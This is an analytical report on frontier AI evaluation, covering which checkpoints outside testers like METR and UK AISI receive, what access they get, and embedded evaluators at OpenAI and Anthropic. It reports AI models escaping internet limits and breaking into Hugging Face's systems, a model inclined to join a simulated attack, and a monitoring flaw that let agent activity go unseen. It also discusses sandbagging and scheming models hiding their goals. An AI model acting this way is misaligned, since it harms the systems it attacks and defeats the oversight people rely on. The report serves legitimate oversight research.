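| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |
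| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Microsoft scored 50% for promising to retest models at least every six months to see what fine-tuning and tools had added to their capabilities. Anthropic also scored 50%, for taking widely available enhancements into account. Anthropic's perfect score for retesting appears to reflect its older policy, since version 3 of the policy came out while Stelling and colleagues were finishing their study.

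The grades measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with a low score may still test carefully. For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss against a hypothetical well-funded attacker, even though its framework scored only 25% for enhancements. But outsiders can't judge whether a company's margin is large enough unless the company states it, and hardly any do.

### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it are expected to match their elicitation to what realistic attackers could do, and to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. They must update their risk report to the EU's AI Office if a change, such as further post-training, new tools or more computing time per task, undermines the report's reasoning. For their most capable models,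 they must generally update it at least every six months.

The Code also lets a developer do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and must not bring any materially different route to harm. This is stricter than requiring the new model to be no more capable overall, because a lower score in hacking cannot offset a higher one in virology. Light benchmarks can still miss a difference that only longer tests or human trials would show.

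California's SB 53 leaves more decisions to developers. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It does not specify how hard they must try to draw out a model's abilities, and it has no category for similarly safe models. Developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report.

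According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. It would be fairly easy to show that a company had broken a promise to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, but much harder to prove that it had wrongly judged a model not to be "significantly more capable".

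## Which version outside evaluators are given

A safety margin has to cover whatever a developer changes between the test and the release, so anyone judging the margin needs to know which version the testers had. Developers largely decide which version external evaluators test and for how long. Since the GPT-4 tests of 2023, evaluators have sometimes received the released model and sometimes an earlier one.

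### The two checkpoints of o1

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024. Its system card (OpenAI, 2024) covers a near-final checkpoint and the released one. OpenAI tested the released version for refusals, invented facts, bias and resistance to known jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals). It ran its preparedness tests, which look for dangerous abilities such as hacking, on the near-final checkpoint. Outside red teamers were also given the near-final checkpoint. The tests most relevant to an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, therefore did not cover the released model.

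Between the two checkpoints, OpenAI trained o1 to follow instructions and formats better. OpenAI called the changes incremental, noted that the base model was the same, and judged that the earlier results still applied. That judgment depends on premise 3 of the inability argument, that later training adds little to the dangerous ability. The shared base model is weak support for this premise, since DeepSeek got a fivefold gain in mathematics from further training of one base model. The small size of the changes is better support, but agents often fail because they follow instructions poorly, so even a small improvement there could change the results.

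Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, highlighted METR's estimate that about 70% of the failures it saw when testing the model were probably spurious, including failures to use tools correctly. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks, and 42 of its 60 failures are spurious. If better instruction following fixes half of those 42, the agent passes 61 tasks, even though it reasons no better.

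Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had finished a first draft of his review before he realised that much of the card described a different checkpoint. He objected that OpenAI had not run the tests behind its safety decision on the released model, and had not explained this clearly. He also thought many of the preparedness scores were too low to believe, even for a weaker checkpoint. He saw no sign that OpenAI had run these tests on o1 pro, a version that spends more computing time on each answer.

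The card misled other readers too. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, saw that o1 scored below o1-preview on some of OpenAI's own benchmarks. He guessed that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time.

OpenAI's explanation came informally from an employee who posts online as Roon. In posts that Mowshowitz collected, Roon said that OpenAI had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released model was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". Roon was not sure why the company had not communicated this better, and argued that preparedness tests are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on 11 December which results reflected the released model, and two days later he had no substantive reply.

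Roon's argument doesn't work because a low score on a weaker checkpoint can't show that a stronger model is low-risk. That would require an upper bound on risk, and OpenAI wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that its preparedness results "should still be seen as a lower bound for potential risks". It listed fine-tuning, extra prompting and longer runs as ways to exceed those results. Testing a weaker checkpoint puts the lower bound even further below the stronger model's potential risks.

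Mowshowitz overstated the problem in thinking that the refusal and jailbreak tests also weren't run on the released model. OpenAI lists them as tests of the release. He was probably also wrong to assume that METR tested the full o1, which made the problem look smaller. METR was one of the external red teamers, and OpenAI lists their work under the near-final checkpoint.

In the card, OpenAI also reports that an automatic monitor flagged 0.17% of o1's responses as deceptive, but describes the responses the monitor checked as coming from o1-preview. Even a reader who knows about the two checkpoints can't be sure which model the figure applies to.

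### o3-mini and GPT-4.5

OpenAI did better with o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released on 31 January 2025. It again gave outside red teamers a near-final checkpoint, which it also used for two persuasion tests with human participants. It ran all its other tests, including the rest of the preparedness tests, on the released version. This division is sensible because tests with people take a long time to arrange, while a developer can rerun automated tests in days.

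OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before releasing the model in February 2025, along with some technical information and results from its own tests. METR had about as long with o1-preview. A week is enough time to run an existing set of tasks, but it leaves little time to read the failed runs, fix whatever is easy to fix and try again, as METR's own guidelines recommend.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on models, dated from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download these models' weights, so METR needed no permission and could be sure it had the released version, but it could only start after the release. Even when working in partnership with the developer, METR published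 its full report on o1 eight weeks after the model's release.

### METR's access in 2026

METR's access to models had improved by 2026. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, which it did not have for GPT-4, o1 or GPT-4.5. It also had what it calls a "railfree" version and could read the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic gave METR ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and the same with Claude Opus 5.5, according to METR (2026) reports published on 1 September and three weeks later. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the observations METR (2026) published were almost seven weeks old when they appeared.

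In all four cases, METR worked through an API, a connection that lets outsiders' programs send prompts to a model on the developer's computers.

| Model | METR's report | What METR could use | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | Final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, raw reasoning | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | API access with visible reasoning | 10 business days |
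| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | API access, used for five tasks | 10 business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | API access to a snapshot elsewhere called "Model 3 Early" | Observations dated 23 September |

METR's snapshot of Mythos 5.2 may not have matched the released model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, 47 days after METR's observations. By comparison, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 only 21 days apart. In a separate report, METR calls the snapshot "Model 3 Early", which suggests that Anthropic also had a later version. This evidence does not prove that the weights changed, but it would be unwise to assume that they did not. Until the two versions are shown to match, applying a reassuring finding about the snapshot to the release depends on premise 3.

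UK AISI first tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes a later UK AISI report that found a substantial gap between the abilities of that version and the final one. A safety margin based on the first test would have had to cover that gap as well as any abilities users might add.

METR also had an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which it later used as a baseline for Claude Mythos 5. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, METR (2026) found that Mythos 5 generally did better than the checkpoint. If the released Mythos Preview was also stronger than the checkpoint on these tasks, the comparison overstated Mythos 5's improvement. Such an overstatement is fairly harmless when the worry is that a new model is too capable. But comparing an early checkpoint of a new model with the final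 version of an old one would make the new model look safer than it is.

### What each kind of access adds to a negative result

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and look at outputs. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the model's internal activity and fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model, such as documentation, details of the training data and the developer's test results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) treats time as a separate question and argues that wider access can reduce false negatives, where a test misses an ability the model has.

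Access to the *final weights* is the only one of these that directly addresses premise 3. In the earlier notation, it removes the developer's later training from *d*, leaving only what users and attackers add. This benefit lasts only until the developer's next update. The others help shrink *g*, the ability that the testers failed to bring out. Testers with the final weights can still badly underestimate the model if their method is weak. Even an excellent method, used on an early checkpoint, can give results that are accurate for that checkpoint but wrong for the release.

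A *version without safeguards* is meant to prevent refusals, which tend to occur on exactly the tasks testers care about, but the phrase can mean different things. Anthropic at one point describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, apparently meaning that it lacks the filters placed around the general-release version. Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, presumably because Anthropic had trained it to. Only the helpful-only version lacks that training. Anthropic gives its external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. A report on a negative result should therefore specify whether the developer had removed the filters, the refusal training or both.

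Fine-tuning matters most when a model might be underperforming on purpose, or sandbagging. In the experiments with hidden abilities, training on a few good examples often recovered skills that prompting missed. METR's list of what OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol does not include fine-tuning. A version without refusals is a partial substitute, but in the auditing game, training Cedar and Oak not to refuse did nothing to stop them from sandbagging. If GPT-5.6 Sol had scored low, METR would have had trouble ruling out sandbagging.

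*Raw reasoning* helps a tester find out why a model failed. The model may have misread the task, lacked a skill, or decided not to try, and METR's guidelines treat each of these differently. A summary could leave out the sentence that distinguishes them. Access to the model's *internal activity* can reveal more, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. But this evidence is harder to interpret, as the auditors found with their probes. Casper and colleagues make a stronger case for white-box access as a way to search for failures, since a tester who can see how the output depends on the model's internals can search directly for damaging inputs instead of guessing.

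Better documentation is probably the easiest improvement to make. When METR tested o1, it did not know what format OpenAI had trained the model to use for tools, and the failures it considered spurious included failures to use tools. A page of instructions might have prevented many of these tool-use failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its coding agent.

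METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic and on background knowledge of trends and earlier models, with its own tests as a supplement. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. No outside group could run 212 benchmarks in ten days, so this gave METR a much broader view than it could have had alone. But the result depends on Anthropic having run those benchmarks well and reported them honestly, and METR could check only a small part of the evidence itself.

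Time limits all of the above. Suppose it takes two working days to run the tasks, read the failures and improve the scaffolding. A tester with five working days can do this twice, and one with ten can do it five times. METR's example protocol and UK AISI's most thorough tests both take weeks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) tells customers that METR and the biosecurity tester Frontier Design examined the model before release. This is more informative alongside METR's own account, which describes a "preliminary evaluation" of ten business days with five tasks.

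These kinds of access do not substitute well for one another. An extra month does not help a tester who has the wrong checkpoint, and a tester with only two days can make limited use of full access to the weights. For an ordinary negative result, the final checkpoint and good documentation probably add the most relative to the effort of providing them. If sandbagging is a serious possibility, fine-tuning access adds more than either.

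### Reporting results with and without safeguards

A test without safeguards measures what someone could get from the model by stealing it or breaking through its protections, while a test with safeguards measures what an ordinary user could get. If a developer publishes only the results with safeguards, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal. Readers still need those results to judge how much risk remains in the product.

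The two results are most useful together:

| Score without safeguards | Score with safeguards | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | The model lacks the ability, if the testers tried hard enough |
| High | Low | The model has the ability, and the safeguards are blocking it |
| High | High | The safeguards do not cover this use |
| Low | High | The version without safeguards is a poor guide to the released model |

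The case in the last row should be rare, but it would be an important warning. Training that removes refusals can damage a model in other ways, and someone who tested only the helpful-only version would have no way to notice the damage.

The second row describes a model whose safety depends on its safeguards, so the developer needs evidence about those safeguards to show that the model is safe. Under its policy at the time of o1, OpenAI already rated each model's risk before and after mitigations, and allowed deployment only if the rating after mitigations was "medium" or below.

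Anthropic's recent results show how much the findings can depend on which version is tested. In a test of whether a model can plan and carry out a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its danger thresholds for manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That result alone overstates the risk from the product, which has those safeguards, but it also shows how much the product's safety depends on them working.

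Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so its score without them matters much more than its score with them. Both scores matter for a closed model, and their relative importance depends on how hard the safeguards are to bypass and how well the developer protects the weights.

### Why developers limit access

Of developers' three main reasons for limiting access, secrecy most affects what the public sees. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using much more internal information than it had for its usual tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

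That is a stronger reason to limit publication than to limit evaluators' access. METR saw the evidence and could still publish its main conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The public cannot check those conclusions, but they are better founded than if Anthropic had withheld the evidence from METR too.

The terms for ordinary tests also give developers some control over what gets published. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.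 Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of Anthropic's models, and METR approved the final text.

Money is less of a problem, at least with METR, which accepts no payment for this work, although developers have given it free access to models. METR still depends on developers' goodwill to be invited back. There is no sign that this dependence has softened its reports, and METR is often blunt about their limits, but a less established evaluator might find it harder to be so direct.

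The second reason is security. A helpful-only version would be valuable to a criminal, and each extra person with access to the weights makes a leak more likely. Casper and colleagues acknowledge these risks but think developers can manage them. A tester can inspect or fine-tune a model through a special interface without holding a copy of the weights, or can work on the developer's premises under a legal agreement. They seem right about most of the access discussed here. OpenAI, for example, gave METR API access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards.

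Of the reasons for not giving outside evaluators the final checkpoint, delay is the hardest to rebut. That checkpoint may be ready only shortly before the planned release, so a month of outside testing could delay sales by a month while competitors release their own models. Roon gave a version of this explanation for o1, writing that progress was so rapid that OpenAI had to write more system cards. Evaluators are short of time too. METR's reports on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 and its observations on Mythos 5.2 all date from a 23-day period.

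A developer could avoid most of the delay by having outside evaluators run their slow tests on a near-final checkpoint, then run the same quick automated tests on both that checkpoint and the final one. If the scores match, the developer has some evidence that the slow results still apply. OpenAI divided its tests for o3-mini in a partly similar way.

The quick tests would need to be fairly large. If both versions pass about 40% of 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 percentage points, assuming independent runs. A developer could therefore miss a gain of 10 points. With 400 tasks, the margin falls to about 7 points, and giving both versions the same tasks should reduce it further. The tests also have to use tasks that the new training might affect. After training a model to follow instructions better, a developer would learn more from rerunning agent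 tasks than multiple-choice questions.

### Government testers

Government institutes face the same problem. The US and UK AI safety institutes both tested o1 before its release, but OpenAI wrote only that they had "a version" of the model, and left their results out of its system card. Mowshowitz hoped this was the released version but could not tell. UK AISI's experience with Mythos Preview shows that even a well-staffed government tester may get an early version first and find out later how much stronger the final one is.

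The US institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The department's role in frontier releases grew in 2026. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes Commerce as deciding who could use the most powerful model then available, while competing with the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

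Thirty days would be a clear improvement on the week METR had with GPT-4.5. It is roughly the time METR's example protocol needs, and it would give UK AISI time for some of its slower tests. But "up to" thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer much less and still comply with the framework.

If a developer keeps training the model during those 30 days of early access, it will release a version the government has not tested. Testers can have both enough time and the version that will be released only if the developer stops changing the model when it hands it over, or gives them the final checkpoint for a second, shorter round of testing before release.

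## Testing during training and evaluators inside the companies

Testing the final checkpoint makes clear which model the results apply to. But by the time that checkpoint exists, the developer has already trained the model, stored its weights and perhaps used the model in its own research. The five premises of the inability argument support a conclusion only about the released model, so even if all five hold, they do not limit the harm that could happen before release.

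### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, is an early statement of this problem. Company policies at the time concentrated on tests before public release, much as carmakers crash-test a car before selling it. METR thought this made sense only if most of the danger came from customers. It described three dangers that do not depend on customers at all:

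- Thieves could steal the weights and use the model themselves.
- Employees could misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons.
- The model could pursue goals nobody intended, during training or internal use, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers.

Theft of the weights is harder to undo than misuse by customers or staff. A developer can stop customer misuse by taking the model offline and staff misuse by ending internal use. But the weights remain worth stealing as long as anyone holds them, even if the holder never trains or runs the model again. A capability test cannot prevent theft, but a developer can use an early one to judge how well it needs to guard the weights.

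METR thought pre-release tests were probably necessary to prevent misuse by outsiders, and wanted developers to keep them. It also wanted developers to forecast abilities before training, test earlier, improve security and monitoring, and tell the public more about unreleased models. By late 2025, METR (2025) was planning to regularly assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time.

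### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing got around the limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* notes that this happened during safety testing. Anthropic and Meta models also entered other companies' systems while accidentally connected to the internet during tests.

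Apollo Research concluded in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught an incident that happened much earlier in development. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, went further and wrote that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". That view is reasonable for misaligned models but fits misuse less well, since someone outside the company who wants help with a weapon usually has to wait for the release.

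Testing earlier would not have solved the problem either, because a test of hacking ability gives the model a chance to hack. The testers have to build an enclosure strong enough to hold the model, so they need a rough upper bound on its ability before they can safely measure it. If they take that bound from the last model's results, they rely on the same kind of extrapolation used to set a safety margin.

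### Waiting before staff use

In 2025, METR asked developers, at a minimum, to test models for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. Developers would have to wait for the tests to finish before using a model widely, and the most thorough tests take several weeks.

OpenAI has since adopted a checkpoint of this kind. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it announced that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and then to release. It also introduced safety cases, which set out the evidence that an activity is safe. This partly meets METR's request, but a review gives testers extra time only if the company holds the model back until they finish.

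Waiting for test results slows a company whose researchers rely on AI, because they have to spend those weeks working with an older model. The delay slows them more as models become more useful, which is also when the tests matter most. METR's word "widespread" leaves room for a small group to use the model under close monitoring while the tests run. But a waiting period can't prevent harm during training or during the tests themselves.

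### Why an earlier checkpoint may show more

An early test can underestimate the final model's capabilities because later training adds to them. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is about the reverse problem, in which a warning sign is visible in an intermediate checkpoint but gone from the final one.

Apollo is mainly concerned with *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. It argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if two conditions both hold:

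1. The model is good at choosing when to misbehave, so it does nothing blatant while its developers have effective oversight.
2. Its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to work out how it would act in other situations.

Halfway through training, a model might already have the wrong goals but still be clumsy or write down its plans in plain language. Further training could make it more skilful and its reasoning harder to follow without changing the goals. A tester who saw only the final checkpoint would then find no sign of those goals.

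Some evidence supports parts of this account. OpenAI found that by the end of a run of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, the model's reasoning about its situation had sometimes become so elaborate that researchers struggled to answer even simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in an alignment test. However, the model's explicit mentions of being tested had risen sharply over the same kind of training, so not every warning sign fades.

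*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which a reward-seeking Anthropic model known as "Hacker-Opus" was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model. The case shows that standard tests can miss a serious problem, but not that testing an earlier checkpoint would have revealed it.

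Apollo thinks scheming is probably much easier to detect during training, but calls itself "very uncertain" about this. It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, and that one might be undetectable at every stage. It argues that the possibility is serious enough to justify building the practice now. Apollo has an interest in the answer because it plans to carry out these assessments itself.

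A model's abilities usually grow during training, so the final checkpoint is the best one for measuring what it can do. But visible signs of bad intentions may fade as training continues, so intermediate checkpoints may be better for finding out what the model would choose to do.

Testing intermediate checkpoints can also support premise 2, that the test would have shown the ability if the model had it. Suppose a model's score on a hacking test rises from 20% to 35% to 50% over three checkpoints, then falls to 15% in the final version. The fall could come from refusals, a bug or sandbagging, and the developer would have to find out which. An outside tester with only the final version would see 15% and have no reason to be suspicious.

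### Three ways to examine a training run

Apollo divides training-run assessments according to what the evaluator gets to see.

*Checkpoint tests* use saved copies of the model (checkpoints), and the evaluator never sees the training data. The developer can run the evaluator's tests and return the results, or let the evaluator use the checkpoints directly. Direct use is more informative because the evaluator can follow up on unexpected results. Apollo thinks developers could start with the simpler arrangement right away.

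*Data inspections* cover the material used in training, including worked examples, reinforcement learning tasks, reward systems and records of the model's attempts. A checkpoint test might show a model gaming its training in an artificial scenario, but evaluators can learn only from the training records whether it also did so in real training and was rewarded.

The records can also help identify the cause. A developer can remove one faulty dataset much more easily than a pressure spread across hundreds of tasks, so Apollo worries that a company's own staff will have an incentive to settle on the cause that is easier to fix. Companies do check their training tasks, but Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not measured how well its checks work and has admitted that some problematic tasks got through.

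*Process reviews* examine how the developer responded to problems during the training run. If a model starts cheating, for example, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the faulty grader, or continue training with added examples of better behaviour. Either response may be sensible, but a developer that adds examples of nicer-looking reasoning whenever it sees something alarming may eventually teach the model little more than how to make its reasoning look good.

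Suppose each fix has an 80% chance of removing a problem and a 20% chance of only hiding it. After ten independent fixes, the chance that at least one problem remains hidden is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The final checkpoint could look equally clean whether the problems were removed or hidden, so the reviewer needs the record of what the developer changed and why. Apollo expects process reviews to expose fewer trade secrets than data inspections, but admits that nobody knows how much correction of this kind is too much.

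Secrecy is the main obstacle to data inspections. Some secrets, such as training data, are valuable only in bulk, and a company can protect them by keeping all analysis on its own computers and limiting what leaves. A secret that fits in a sentence, such as a new training method, is harder to protect because an evaluator who learns it can't unlearn it. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

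Evaluators can do these assessments while training continues, so they need not delay the release as final-version tests can. That would help with the growing shortage of testing time. Some testers told Axios that companies now give them days with a model, when they used to get weeks.

### From outside testing to embedded evaluators

An evaluator who wants to inspect training data or internal monitoring usually has to work inside the company. METR first tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which could then escape monitoring. A tester with access only to the model could not have found this flaw, because it was in Anthropic's software.

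METR and Redwood Research then investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices in July and August, spending six days there instead of the planned two. They still could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

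Charnock and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI later that month, set out seven questions that such arrangements have to settle:

- which systems and practices evaluators can examine
- how they gather information
- how long they stay
- when the assessment takes place
- what terms they work under
- what they can publish
- whom they alert to a serious problem

They recommend continuous access, because a company's models, tools and monitoring can change soon after a visit ends. The US nuclear regulator already keeps at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present. AI evaluators would have the same access as staff doing similar work and would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from the reports, but could not remove findings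 just because it disliked them.

Evaluators who spend a long time inside a company can become too friendly with their hosts. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' coworkers outside the company review the findings, and that evaluators wait before taking a job at a company they assessed. Their proposal excludes tests of the final checkpoint, since an API is usually enough for those. Embedded evaluators would therefore add to those tests, not replace them.

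### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced its first four embedded evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them are new to this kind of work at the company: Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Apollo Research and Transluce describe their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

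| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control in training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Use of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records, with METR setting priorities within agreed limits |
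| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with at least one internal-only model |

Of the four, METR has the task closest to what Apollo proposed in July, since it can compare checkpoints from one run and look for failures that OpenAI missed. None of them is assigned to measure the final version's capabilities. Their findings could still affect a capability bound, for example by showing that a model performed below its ability on tests.

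The agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to staff. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

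OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving the evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but he fears that the company is retreating from its earlier pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

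OpenAI's control over publication is a more serious limit than the lack of internal messages. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need logs or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

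Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap in a programme partly meant to address risks before release, because the public cannot examine those models in any other way. Transluce will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but whether this protects the public depends on what the committee does with the results.

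### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, is the best example so far of what deep access can produce. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

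METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, based on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

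Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models made that interpretation much less plausible.

Faster progress also makes capability tests go out of date sooner. If time horizons started growing twice as fast too, a developer that had been testing every six months would have to test every three months to keep the same safety margin. This is only a rough guide, because METR measured benchmark scores here, not time horizons.

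METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The two versions are consistent, but a reader of the public one would probably have imagined a smaller number. METR said publicly that the report understated the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

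With internal data, METR could make its own estimate of whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) could say only that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

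Readers cannot check most of that estimate because Anthropic redacted evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The bottleneck details are particularly important because METR concluded that nothing obvious would stop the acceleration. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

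Brookings, a US think tank, titled its 2026 article about embedded evaluators *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. That describes the public's position well, since METR had the access and most readers have only its judgement. METR itself accepts that the public has to rely on that judgement too much. Still, METR's access revealed how the public and private reports differed. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks they were worth accepting to get the report, and suggests that Congress ask for the full version.

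Besides controlling publication, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. Charnock and colleagues recommend an agreement that fixes evaluators' rights in advance. This would make it harder for a company to withdraw part of an assessment once it had begun.

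METR disclosed other weaknesses. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The estimate also depended heavily on benchmark scores, and Anthropic's models were approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

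## When tests are too easy to set an upper limit

The inability argument starts with a model failing a test. Once models pass most of the tasks, premise 1 is false, and there is no negative result to apply to the released model. Even if a developer proved that the released model was identical to the tested checkpoint, the test would not set an upper limit on its capabilities.

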